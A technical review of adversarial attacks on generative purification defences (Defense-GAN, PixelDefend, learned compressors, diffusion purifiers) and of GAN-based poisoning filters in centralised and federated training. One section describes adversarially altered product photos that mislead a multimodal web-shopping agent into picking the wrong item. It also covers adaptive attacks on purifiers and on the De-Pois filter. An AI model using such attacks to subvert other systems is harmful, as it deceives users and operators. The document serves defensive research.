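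Song and colleagues tried to attack the complete system by unrolling the purification into one deep network. The attack took about ten hours of computing time on 100 images and returned them unchanged, because the gradients had vanished. They took this as one of three reasons to think that adversarial examples for the whole system were hard to find in general. The second was that standard optimisation methods had trouble increasing an image's probability under the PixelCNN, which should also hinder gradient-based attackers. The third was that the generator and the classifier had been trained separately, so the same change would rarely fool both. They released their code and invited attacks.

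Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% at about the same perturbation bound. Their reconstruction of the defence differed from the original in using PixelCNN++ (an improved version of the generator) and a classifier with 95% accuracy on clean images. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier trained on iterative adversarial examples gave no more robustness than that training alone, which kept accuracy at 47% on CIFAR-10 at the same bound.

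BPDA probably worked better on PixelDefend than on Defense-GAN because BPDA assumes that the purified image resembles the input. PixelDefend ensures this by changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels. Defense-GAN has no such limit and can return quite a different image.

### Searching latent codes with added noise

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues met the challenge from Carlini's talk in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). The paper's 2019 revision reports an attack that reduces Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still credits this work with breaking the defence.

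Jalal and colleagues began with a general attack on any defence that projects images onto a generator range. It looks for a pair of latent codes, *z* and *z′*, that generate nearly the same image but receive very different outputs from the classifier *C*:

$$\sup_{z,\,z'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(C(G(z)),\, C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert G(z) - G(z') \rVert_2 \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

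The limit on the distance comes from the triangle inequality. In this formula, *η* is the largest distance from the range at which the defence still accepts an image, and *ε* is the attacker's budget. Suppose the defence accepts both a real image and an altered copy at most *ε* away. Each is within *η* of its reconstruction, so the two reconstructions are at most *η* + *ε* + *η* apart. Every possible attack on the defence therefore corresponds to a pair that the search covers. If the worst pair produces only a small difference in output, no attack within the budget can do much harm.

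Jalal and colleagues call the attack "overpowered" because the attacker chooses both images and decides where the defender's search ends. In the two-dimensional example, the codes for (0.49, 0) and (0.51, 0) would make a successful pair even if neither point was a real image. This freedom helps the search find weaknesses in a classifier, but a successful pair is not yet an attack on a real system. On CelebA faces, the classifier gave the two images different labels in more than half of the pairs that met the distance limit, but none of those pairs changed the output once the images went through the complete defence. The researchers attributed this to the imperfect projection, which had also stopped Evaluation A.

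To break Defense-GAN on MNIST, they had to start from a given test digit, so they searched for one code instead of two. The attack is close to Evaluation A, with noise added to deal with the imperfect search:

1. Find the code *z\** whose generated image is closest to the digit *x*, and start there.
2. Generate the image for the current code and make 100 copies, each with random noise of a fixed length *σ* added.
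3. Compute, for each copy, the classifier's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the true class, and add up the results.
4. Change the code to increase this total. At the same time, adjust a penalty that grows when the image is further from *x* than the budget allows.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, run the whole procedure several times, and keep the result that fools the classifier most strongly.

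Athalye and colleagues had used the averaging in steps 2 and 3, known as expectation over transformation, against defences that alter their input at random. Here the noise simulates the unpredictable error of Defense-GAN's search. If the classifier gets most noisy versions of an image wrong, it will probably still get the image wrong when the search returns a slightly different reconstruction. In the two-dimensional example, the attacker would aim for (0.53, 0) instead of (0.501, 0), so that a search error of 0.02 would no longer make the attack fail.

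Jalal and colleagues limited the distortion to ‖*G(z)* − *x*‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051, a total L2 distance of about 4.0. That is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white or to shift all 784 by about 36 grey levels. They took the limit from Evaluation B, so their result is comparable with the 55%. The limit is nearly twice the mean distortion in Evaluation A but less than half the 8.4 that a fast gradient sign attack with *ε* = 0.3 can reach. Samangouei and colleagues had reported about 99% accuracy for their best MNIST classifiers under that attack.

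Jalal and colleagues tested two versions of the defence. The version from Evaluation B used 20,000 search steps and 20 restarts, and with *σ* = 0.5 the new attack fooled it on 97% of the 10,000 test digits. The original version, with 200 steps and ten restarts, was harder to attack because such a short search returns quite different reconstructions from one run to the next. The attacker therefore tried six noise lengths from 1 to 3.5 for each digit, which reduced accuracy to 5%. Because the defence is random, trying several noise lengths per digit may slightly overstate the attack's success, but not by enough to make the defence effective.

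The comparison between the two versions also suggests that better tuning would not fix Defense-GAN. A search a hundred times longer did not help against this attack, and the greater unpredictability of a short search did not help much either.

### Using the attack to train a classifier

Having concluded that projection does not protect a classifier, Jalal and colleagues used the generator for a different purpose. Their "robust manifold defence" is a form of adversarial training in which the generator supplies the difficult examples. The training objective combines two goals, with a weight *μ* between 0 and 1:

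$$\min_\theta \; \mu \cdot \Big[\text{worst disagreement over nearby pairs } G(z), G(z')\Big] + (1-\mu) \cdot \Big[\text{average loss on the training set}\Big]$$

Here *θ* stands for the classifier's weights. The attacker searches for the worst pair, the classifier learns to treat both images alike, and the process repeats. In the two-dimensional example, this training would push the boundary away from (0.5, 0) and towards where the true label changes.

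Ordinary adversarial training looks for difficult examples only near real training images. Jalal and colleagues observed that a classifier trained this way could reach 100% accuracy on attacked MNIST training digits, while its accuracy on attacked test digits levelled off at about 90%. The generator can supply difficult images that are not variants of any training digit. Searching over latent codes is also easier than searching over pixels, because a code contains far fewer numbers than an image.

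The MNIST experiment started from a classifier trained on iterative adversarial examples with an L2 bound of 1.5. The researchers then found 50 pairs with the latent search, changed the classifier's weights by one small step to reduce its disagreement on them, and resumed ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data. About ten rounds of this produced the final classifier. The generator was the decoder of a variational autoencoder, not a GAN.

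At a bound of 1.5, the final classifier labelled 96.26% of attacked test digits correctly. Ordinary adversarial training reached 89.93%, and TRADES, a 2019 method that gives up some accuracy on unattacked inputs for robustness, reached 91.88%. At a bound of 2.5, the final classifier scored 95.21%, while adversarial training fell to 76.09% and TRADES to 69.59%.

These results call for caution because the reported tests used only projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one. The final classifier trained only with a bound of 1.5, yet it lost about one percentage point when the bound rose to 2.5. This could reflect real robustness or a broken gradient. Raising the bound until the attack always succeeds, or attacking through a substitute model, would help distinguish the two. Both bounds are also smaller than the distance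 of 4.0 that broke Defense-GAN, so the results do not show how the new classifier would have fared in that test.

The experiment also exposed a risk of training on generated images. With too many pairs, the classifier could adapt to artefacts of the generator and guess at random on real digits, even those in its training set. One batch of 50 pairs after every five passes through the real data gave the best results. If real images lie far from the generator's range, *η* also has to be large, and the search then allows pairs so different that the classifier may be wrong to treat them alike. Jalal and colleagues warn that this could make the classifier overly defensive and less robust on real images.

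## Realistic reconstruction since Defense-GAN: compressors and diffusion models under attack

Defense-GAN rebuilt images with a generator that drew digits well but clothing rather badly. Image generators have improved a great deal since 2018, so its defeat doesn't settle whether a better one could make purification work at test time. Two other kinds of model have since replaced the GAN in front of the classifier. Learned image compressors encode a picture compactly and then rebuild it, and some were trained with a discriminator. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step. Researchers have tested both on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes and a far harder test than MNIST.

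### How a learned compressor rebuilds a photograph

A learned compressor is an autoencoder designed to save storage space. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of numbers and rounds them so that they take up fewer bits, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the rounded numbers. Rounding discards fine detail, so a defender runs every incoming image through the compressor in the hope of removing any adversarial perturbation too. This doesn't require a search like Defense-GAN's or retraining the classifier.

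Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested this defence and argued that its strength depends on how realistic the rebuilt images look. They write the usual training loss of a compressor as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda \mathcal{D} - \beta \mathcal{R}$$

The first term counts the bits. The distortion 𝒟 is the average distance between a photograph and its reconstruction. The realism ℛ is −*d*(*p_X̂*, *p_X*), where *d* measures how far the distribution of reconstructions lies from the distribution of real photographs. The weights *λ* and *β* balance the three terms.

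A reconstruction can be close to the original without looking realistic, and vice versa. If the code no longer records the exact leaves of a tree, a decoder that minimises distortion tends to produce a green blur, which is never very far from the original. A realistic decoder produces leaves that look right but were not on that tree. Compressors face a proven trade-off in which increasing realism eventually makes the output less close to the original.

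A GAN's generator is trained to match its output distribution to the real one, which is realism in this sense, so using a discriminator is a natural way to raise ℛ. Of the models Räber and colleagues tested, HiFiC is the only one they describe as GAN-trained. Its plainer counterpart, Hyperprior, is designed only for few bits and low distortion, as are ELIC and ordinary JPEG. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable realism setting, so each can produce both plain and realistic reconstructions. Räber and colleagues do not explain how these two models were trained for realism, so only HiFiC's results bear directly on GANs.

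JPEG compression was an early defence of this kind to be broken. One group had recommended it, but in 2017 Shin and Song wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and used its gradients to bypass the defence entirely.

### Attacks on the compressors

Räber and colleagues placed each compressor in front of two standard ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They attacked each combination with projected gradient descent, usually for ten steps, at bounds of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

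The attackers differed in what they knew and tried. One ignored the compressor, and another computed exact gradients through both the compressor and the classifier. Others used BPDA, the gradient substitution that had partly broken Defense-GAN. They either computed gradients as if the compressor did nothing or used the gradient of a U-Net trained to imitate its output. Another tried to make the compressor distort the image as much as possible. Against the adjustable models, the researchers also took gradients from the same compressor at a different realism setting.

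The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images and its lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, in per cent. The researchers ran fewer kinds of attack on MRIC than on the others.

| Compressor | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30 | 5.19 | 0.24 |
| ELIC | 60.03 | 16.43 | 4.98 |
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| HiFiC (GAN-trained) | 61.53 | 11.83 | 6.65 |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.80 | 26.68 | 12.20 |
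| MRIC, high realism | 63.06 | 39.00 | 21.10 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 16.30 | 8.60 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 34.50 | 21.18 |

The more realistic member of each pair did better at both bounds. The vision transformer showed the same pattern, with CRDR scoring 14.44% at low realism and 28.28% at high realism under a bound of 4/255. Accuracy under attack kept rising with realism over the whole tested range. Distortion, by contrast, works best at an intermediate level, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content.

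The pairs are not equally good evidence. Without a compressor, ResNet-50 labels about 80.6% of clean images correctly. Hyperprior lowers that by only two points, but HiFiC lowers it by nineteen, so HiFiC must discard or alter much more of the image. Its better score under attack could come from those changes as well as from its discriminator. MRIC beats HiFiC easily even at low realism, so realism cannot be the only factor.

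CRDR allows a fairer comparison because the network stays the same and only the realism setting changes. Part of the gain from higher realism arises because ResNet-50 copes better with realistic reconstructions even without an attack. But at 4/255, the high-realism version also kept more of its clean accuracy, 56% compared with 35% for the low-realism version.

### Does realism only hide the gradient?

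The results for Hyperprior show how misleading a single attack can be. Under exact gradients at 4/255, accuracy was 78.84%, about what it would be without an attack. But an attack that ignored the compressor reduced accuracy to 48.76%, and one that used the U-Net reduced it to 0.98%. Defense-GAN had shown the same implausible pattern, in which attacks were less effective when the attacker knew more. Räber and colleagues confirmed that the cause was Hyperprior's gradient, which was useless to the attacker. When they replaced it with random numbers, accuracy after 400 steps hardly changed (79.22% instead of 78.92%).

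To test whether CRDR's advantage also came from obfuscated gradients, they gave the attacker more steps. These tests used 5,000 images and exact gradients, and the figures are accuracies at 4/255.

| Attack steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24 | 36.10 |
| 50 | 9.38 | 23.30 |
| 100 | 8.24 | 20.84 |
| 200 | 7.70 | 19.94 |
| 400 | 7.68 | 19.22 |

At 16/255, 400 steps reduced even the high-realism version's accuracy to 1.30%. Räber and colleagues infer from this that the gradients work, and conclude that the accuracy left at smaller bounds reflects real robustness. Success at a large bound rules out a useless gradient like Hyperprior's, but it doesn't rule out a mediocre one, which could still miss adversarial examples at smaller bounds.

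They also measured how erratically the loss changes between neighbouring images, because erratic changes make gradients unreliable. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the bare classifier, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. Compression therefore makes the changes about six times as erratic by this measure, and higher realism does not increase the effect.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the realistic model's gradients are not fully reliable for building attacks. At 8/255, an attack using high-realism CRDR's own gradients left 24.32% accuracy, while one using gradients from a less realistic setting left 21.18%. Low-realism CRDR did not have this problem, since the best attack on it used its own gradients.

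Two explanations fit these numbers. Räber and colleagues prefer the first, that realism itself makes the classifier harder to fool. The attacker must find a change that survives rounding and still misleads the classifier after the decoder has added new detail. The reconstruction also stays close to the photographs the classifier was trained on, without artefacts that could cause errors on their own. The results in the table support this explanation because they level off, with less than one point lost when the steps doubled from 200 to 400.

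The second reading is that nobody has yet built a good enough attack. Accuracy was 36.10% under a ten-step attack but fell by nearly half when the same attack ran longer, and the comparison across compressors relies mostly on ten-step attacks. Even where accuracy plateaus under one attack method, a different method may lower it further. The researchers did not repeat the experiments with several random seeds, and they name better attacks on realistic compressors as the main task for future work.

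The comparison between settings is sound, but the accuracies are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, as in any test that relies on attacks. Realism probably helps, but nobody has measured how much it helps against a fully effective attack.

Räber and colleagues go further and suggest that perfect realism would be an ideal defence, because it would return every input to the distribution of natural images. The attack on Defense-GAN within the generator's range gives reason to doubt this, because it used images that a perfect reconstruction would leave unchanged. The same problem may appear in Räber and colleagues' own pictures. When they attacked realistic CRDR, the invented textures changed, but the results still looked natural to a person.

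The practical benefit is small. Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven of the strongest publicly ranked ImageNet classifiers, all made robust by adversarial training. These classifiers scored between 58.0% and 70.7% at 4/255 without the compressor, far above anything in the tables here. Adding it lowered every score, by 3.9 to 6.0 points. The compressor may discard features that the classifiers rely on, or the classifiers may be overfitted to uncompressed ImageNet images.

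### Adding noise and taking it away

Diffusion models produce more realistic images than the compressors but require much more computation. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used them in a defence called DiffPure, described in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns images into noise. DiffPure runs this process only partway, adding a limited amount of noise to the suspect image, and then uses the model to remove the noise.

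In the usual notation, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; n$$

where *n* is random noise and *ᾱ_t* falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level *t* rises. Suppose *ᾱ_t* is 0.8 and the attacker has shifted a pixel by 8 levels out of 255. The shift shrinks to about 7 levels, while the noise typically moves the pixel by about 57. The clean and attacked images now look much alike to the model, which fills in what it considers likely in both cases.

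*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes a trade-off in choosing the noise level. A long noising process reliably removes the perturbation but also erases content, so the model may rebuild a different picture, while a short one preserves the picture but may leave the perturbation in place. Some later versions guide the denoising with the suspect image, which keeps the result closer to the input.

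Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and faces, and reported that it largely outperformed earlier defences under several strong adaptive attacks. They computed gradients through the denoising process without storing every step. They also reported that purification was too slow for real-time use and that the model could not handle tampering with an image's colours.

### Gradients through the whole chain

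Denoising applies a large network many times in a row, so an attacker who wants exact gradients has to backpropagate through every application. This resembles the long search in Defense-GAN, and it can need more memory than a graphics card has. DiffAttack, published by Kang, Song and Li in 2023, reduces the memory needed by dividing the chain of denoising steps into segments and backpropagating through them one at a time. It also tries to make the intermediate images deviate from their correct reconstructions, instead of relying only on the classifier's final output.

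*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports that DiffAttack lowered the accuracy of diffusion-purified classifiers by about 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and by about 10 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The survey describes such defences as breakable by attacks of this kind. That is fair if "broken" means that the published robustness was too high, but these defences did not collapse as PixelDefend did.

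Lee and Kim's attack, also from 2023, combined projected gradient descent with averaging over many random noise draws. Räber and colleagues quote their ImageNet results at a perturbation size of 4/255. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 75.48% on clean images to 38.71% under attack, and the accuracy of Lee and Kim's own improved purifier fell from 66.21% to 42.15%. Two older adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison scored 33.20% and 28.04% under attack. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested their purifier only with the attack that had worked on DiffPure, rather than designing a new one for it.

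They then attacked Lee and Kim's purifier. Their first attempt used a U-Net to imitate the purifier and took about 2,000 GPU hours. It did not lower accuracy, which was 68.0% without the attack and 69.0% with it. The U-Net probably failed to capture how much the purifier's output varies between runs.

The second attempt used exact gradients on a weakened version with nine denoising steps, with a bound of 8/255 and 100 attack steps. On 64 images that the system had labelled correctly before the attack, accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack. Counting the images that the purifier gets wrong even without an attack, this is about 20% overall. High-realism CRDR scored 8.86% with the same bound and number of steps. The experiment shows that exact gradients succeed where the imitation failed, but 64 images are too few for a firm ranking, and the full purifier may be harder to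 attack than the shortened one.

The test was so small because each high-end GPU could process only 16 images a day. The purifier alone takes more than an hour to process 100 images, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds. A low success rate against a diffusion purifier may therefore reflect the attacker's limited computing power more than the strength of the defence.

Diffusion also makes it harder to isolate the effect of realism. The purifier adds fresh noise on every run, and some researchers think this randomness is the main source of its robustness. The compressors avoid this complication because they always return the same output for a given input.

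### One surrogate purifier, eight targets

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that takes less compute and needs no access to the target's purifier. The attacker optimises each image against a small diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, averaging over five noise draws, and then sends the resulting image to the target. The attack took 2.3 minutes per image.

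Wang and colleagues tested eight purifiers, five of them based on diffusion, on 500 ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Images made by an ordinary attack on the bare classifier fooled DiffPure 6.0% of the time, while images made with the surrogate fooled it 63.6% of the time. Against the other purifiers, the surrogate attack's success rate ranged from 58.0% for ContrastDiff, which is also based on diffusion, to 96.2% for a simple blurring filter with added noise. The paper reports an average of 80.4%, but that includes the classifier with no purifier. The average over the eight purifiers is 79.5%.

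The choice of surrogate mattered. Images made with a plain averaging filter instead of the diffusion model fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. BPDA succeeded only 15.8% of the time, which Wang and colleagues attribute to diffusion purifiers considerably altering even clean images. The same mismatch between the purifier's input and output had hampered BPDA against Defense-GAN.

All the systems used the same undefended ResNet-50, whose weights the attacker knew. The experiment therefore shows that keeping the purifier secret gives little protection when the attacker knows the classifier, but it does not show what happens when both are secret. Wang and colleagues list Defense-GAN and another GAN-based purifier among related defences but did not test them.

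The result supports the view, in the dispute over realism, that earlier attacks were too weak. DiffPure kept about half its clean accuracy in Lee and Kim's figures, but only about 36% of the pictures withstood the attack here at the same bound. The two tests used different images and settings, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. An attacker with full access could also use the surrogate, so DiffPure can be no more robust to that attacker than it was in this test.

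### Purifiers on web pages

In most of these tests, a model labels a single photograph. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind InvGAN) studies a program that reads web pages and acts on them. The program runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes both pictures and text, and has to choose the product the user asked for from five on a shop page. The attacker alters the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

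The purifiers included one with a single fixed noise level, G@0.2, and two versions of Divide-and-Conquer. DC-4 adds more noise to the regions the model attends to than to the rest of the page, and DC-4+ uses a higher noise level for the rest. The table shows how many points of accuracy each defence loses on clean pages, then the percentage of correct choices on 60 attacked pages. In the last column, the attacker optimised the attack through the defence on the same page used for the test.

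| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware of defence | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise only | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| G@0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

The adaptive attacker reduced the diffusion purifiers' accuracy by 8 to 34 points, but they stayed well ahead of JPEG and plain noise. These figures are rough because they come from only 60 pages, and the 95% interval for DC-4's 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. Removing the extra noise in the attended regions from DC-4 hardly changed its accuracy against the unaware attacker. The overall noise level mattered much more. Raising a single fixed level from 0.1 to 0.2 increased accuracy against that attacker from 51.7% to 85.0%. At 0.4 it was 81.7%, and the loss of accuracy on clean pages had grown to 15.5 points.

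Faithful reconstruction was a separate difficulty, because many diffusion purifiers first shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels. A program can't read a shop's sign after this shrinking, though a classifier may still recognise the shop front. On photographs containing text, DC-4 lowered question-answering accuracy by 35.7 points when the input was shrunk, compared with 4.0 points when it processed the full-size picture in tiles.

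Lin and colleagues call their adaptive figures upper bounds, and their checks support this. On 20 pages, they extended the attack from 60 to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.0% with G@0.2, but by only 2.5 points with DC-4. This shows that 60 steps were too few for G@0.2, but the starting values are much higher than in the main test, so we cannot infer the accuracy that would remain after a finished attack.

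In another check, on ten pages, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 128/255, half the brightness scale. The program still chose correctly on 30% of the pages with DC-4 and 35% with G@0.2. An attacker with that much freedom can repaint most of a photo, so the remaining accuracy may be another sign of a weak attack. However, the attacker left the correct product's photo untouched, so the program could still find it. Neither check covered DC-4+, which had the highest accuracy in the main adaptive test.

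## De-Pois: using GAN-made clean data to find poisoned samples

A defender preparing a training pool can throw suspect images away, since no user is waiting for a label. *De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses GANs to help build a filter that deletes suspected poison before training starts. It uses the generated images only for this filter, not to train the final classifier.

### From a trusted set to a threshold

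De-Pois needs a trusted set, which in most of the published tests was a fifth the size of the pool, or roughly 10,000 images for CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues expected trusted data to be too scarce to build a good filter, so the defender first enlarges the set with a conditional GAN. Its loss, *L_cGAN*, is the original GAN loss, except that the generator and discriminator also receive a class label *y*.

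A GAN trained on few images may produce little variety. Chen and colleagues therefore added an "authenticator", a separate classifier that tries to label each generated image. Its cross-entropy loss *L_A* is large when its answer disagrees with the label given to the generator. The discriminator minimises *L_cGAN* + *L_A* and the generator minimises *L_cGAN* − *L_A*. As written, the minus sign rewards the generator for images that the authenticator mislabels, so it may be a misprint. Either way, the authenticator improved the Fréchet Inception Distance on CIFAR-10 from 51.0 to 15.2, compared with 2.1 for real images. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

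The defender adds enough generated images to make the enlarged set about as big as the pool, and then trains a second GAN on it. This one is a conditional version of the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, and its critic *D_w* minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \sim P_g}[D_w(\tilde{x}|y)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_r}[D_w(x|y)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\big[(\lVert \nabla_{\hat{x}} D_w(\hat{x}|y) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\big]$$

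The critic learns to give low scores to the second generator's output, *P_g*, and high scores to the enlarged set, *P_r*. The last term is the usual slope penalty. After training, the defender keeps only the critic, which Chen and colleagues call the "mimic model".

In practice De-Pois is an outlier detector, which is why it works without any information about the classifier it protects. The De-Pois paper describes the mimic model as an imitation of a classifier trained on clean data, and says that De-Pois finds poison by comparing the predictions of the two. But the classifier appears in none of the losses, and the critic returns a single score rather than a class.

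The last step is the threshold. Chen and colleagues observed that the critic's scores for the enlarged set roughly follow a normal distribution, with some mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. De-Pois flags a sample as poisoned if its score is below

$$y_{thr} = \mu - 1.96\,\sigma$$

For CIFAR-10, *μ* was −0.5726 and *σ* was 0.2109, so the threshold was −0.9859. Chen and colleagues describe this as a one-sided test at the 5% level, but only 2.5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. If clean samples scored like the enlarged set, the filter would wrongly flag 2.5% of them. The real figure is probably higher, because the critic was trained on the enlarged set, which leaves out most of the pool.

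Scoring 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took about a tenth of a second on an NVIDIA GTX 1060 graphics card. Training was much slower, at 544 seconds for every 500 synthetic images and 654 seconds for every 500 samples used to train the critic. If these times grow in proportion to the number of images, training for a pool of 50,000 images with 10,000 trusted ones would take about 30 hours.

### Accuracy and false alarms

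Chen and colleagues tested De-Pois against four main attacks. Two of them poisoned CIFAR-10, one with clean-label poisons and one with samples crafted by a GAN. The third flipped labels in Fourclass, a set of 862 points in two dimensions. The fourth poisoned a dataset of 1,460 houses used to train a regression model to predict sale prices.

The De-Pois paper compared its method with five defences, each tested only on attacks it was meant to handle. Deep-kNN removes a sample if most of its nearest neighbours in feature space have a different label, and TRIM keeps the samples that a regression model fits best. The others were DUTI, Sever and CD.

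The table gives results for a trusted set of 20% and one poisoned sample for every five clean ones. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | Accuracy | Recall | F1 | Best rival's accuracy | Clean flagged (inferred) | Poison missed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 86.9 | 93.8 | 92.3 | 90.9 (Deep-kNN) | 6 | 47 |
| GAN-crafted | 78.3 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 63.6 (CD) | – | – |
| Label flips | 92.9 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 84.0 (Sever) | 5 | 23 |
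| Regression | 83.8 | 98.0 | 91.0 | 88.6 (DUTI) | 2 | 87 |

The paper gives no false-alarm rate and doesn't specify whether a "positive" is a clean or a poisoned sample. For three of the attacks, the accuracy, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) are closely consistent with one another if positives are the clean samples and outnumber the poisoned ones five to one. The last two columns rely on that assumption. No simple assumption fits the GAN-crafted row.

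If this is right, the scores make the filter look more effective than it is. A filter that accepted every sample would have an accuracy of 83.3% and an F1 of 90.9%, almost the same as De-Pois's result for the regression attack. Against clean-label poisons, De-Pois would let nearly half of the poison through. The four attacks in the table average 85.5% for accuracy and 87.3% for F1, although Chen and colleagues claim an average above 90% for both.

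### Weak points of the trusted set

A smaller trusted set made the filter worse. With clean-label poisons, cutting the trusted set from 20% of the pool to 5% lowered recall from 93.8% to 74.4%. If recall is again read as the share of clean images the filter kept, it flagged about a quarter of them. Chen and colleagues then cut the trusted set to 0.5%, or about 250 CIFAR-10 images, and average accuracy and F1 fell from about 90% to 70%.

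De-Pois also did worse when the trusted set lacked some of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with every score falling as more classes went missing. A critic trained without trucks cannot be expected to score clean trucks highly, and the conditional GAN cannot generate a class it has no examples of. Chen and colleagues did not test subtler biases, such as a trusted set with only one type of truck.

Poison in the trusted set lowered accuracy and F1 by about 10% on average. Adding more poison had little further effect until the poisoned share passed 20%, after which performance dropped quickly.

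Other defences are far more sensitive to poison in their trusted data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) gave a detector of backdoored images a trusted set of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. It caught 99.95% of the poison when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned. De-Pois may be less sensitive because its critic learns from thousands of samples. Its overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how much poison it misses, so the reported drop could understate the failure.

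Checking the trusted set by eye is unreliable. Zeng and colleagues found that people were good at spotting wrong labels but did little better than chance at picking out clean images when the attacker had changed only the pixels. They proposed a method that splits the pool so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, and reported that it could extract a fully clean subset under a wide range of attacks.

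### An attacker who knows the filter

Chen and colleagues tested no attacks designed to get past De-Pois. In *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022) tried a basic adaptive attack on MNIST. They altered each digit with one fast gradient sign step against the critic and another against the classifier. In the black-box version, they attacked substitutes for both networks.

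They counted an image as a success for the defence if the critic rejected it or the classifier still labelled it correctly. With *ε* = 0.7, the defence succeeded on 21% of the images in the white-box attack. In the black-box attack, it succeeded on 27% according to the results table, although the text says about 40%.

An *ε* of 0.7 is more than twice the usual bound for MNIST, and two steps in the same direction can move a pixel even further. At *ε* = 0.3, the white-box attack still reduced the defence's success to below 40%. At *ε* = 0.7, even an attacker who ignored the critic reduced it to 36%, so the size of the change explains much of the result.

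The experiment shows that a critic is as easy to fool as other networks, but it does not test poisoning, because Anani and colleagues did not report training a model on the accepted images. If those images entered the pool with their correct labels, training on them would resemble adversarial training and might even make the classifier more robust. A full test would need samples that pass the critic and also cause the error the attacker wants after training.

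### Vetting updates in federated learning

De-Pois can inspect each sample because the defender holds all the training data. In federated learning, many participants ("clients") train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting weights to a server, which combines them into the next version. The server never sees the data, so a malicious client can poison its own data or send harmful weights. The server can judge only the weights, and it needs data to test them on.

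Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, generate this test data without any trusted set. In each round, the server trains a generator to produce images that the current shared model assigns to the requested class:

$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\ell(D_w(G(z|y)),\, y)\big]$$

Here *D_w* is the shared model, which replaces the discriminator and stays fixed while the generator trains, and *ℓ* is its classification loss. The generator trains without real images, so its output may be unrecognisable to people. The server tests every client's model on these images and rejects those that score badly. The best versions of the filter reject models that score below the round's average, or split the scores into two clusters and keep the models in the better one.

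In the experiments, the server picked 10 of 100 clients in each of 200 rounds. The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, when 30% of the clients were malicious. It compares the below-average filter with plain averaging and the geometric median, a way of combining updates that limits the influence of outliers.

| Attack | Even data: averaging | Even data: median | Even data: filter | Uneven data: averaging | Uneven data: median | Uneven data: filter |
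|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 89 | 88 | 69 | 61 | 71 |
| Random noise | 11 | 13 | 87 | 12 | 12 | 67 |
| Label flips | 60 | 86 | 87 | 33 | 42 | 62 |
| Reversed updates | 10 | 76 | 88 | 10 | 32 | 41 |
| Opposing the honest average | 10 | 10 | 88 | 10 | 10 | 67 |

When clients had similar data, the filter caught every malicious update and rejected about 4% of honest ones. With no attacker, it rejected 40% of honest updates because some scores always fall below the average, but this did not lower the final accuracy. A fixed threshold was much worse on CIFAR-10, rejecting 97% of honest updates and limiting accuracy to about 56%.

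The filter can fail completely when clients have very different data. On Fashion-MNIST with highly uneven data and no attack, accuracy with the filter was 10%, no better than guessing, while plain averaging reached 85%. This is probably because a client whose data is mostly shoes trains a model that does badly on generated shirts, and so looks malicious. Zafar and colleagues nevertheless describe their filter as resilient to uneven data. They leave backdoors and adaptive attackers to future work. A backdoored model would be hard to catch this way because it behaves normally on images without the trigger. The reference data also depends on the shared model, so an attacker who corrupted the model early could corrupt the test.

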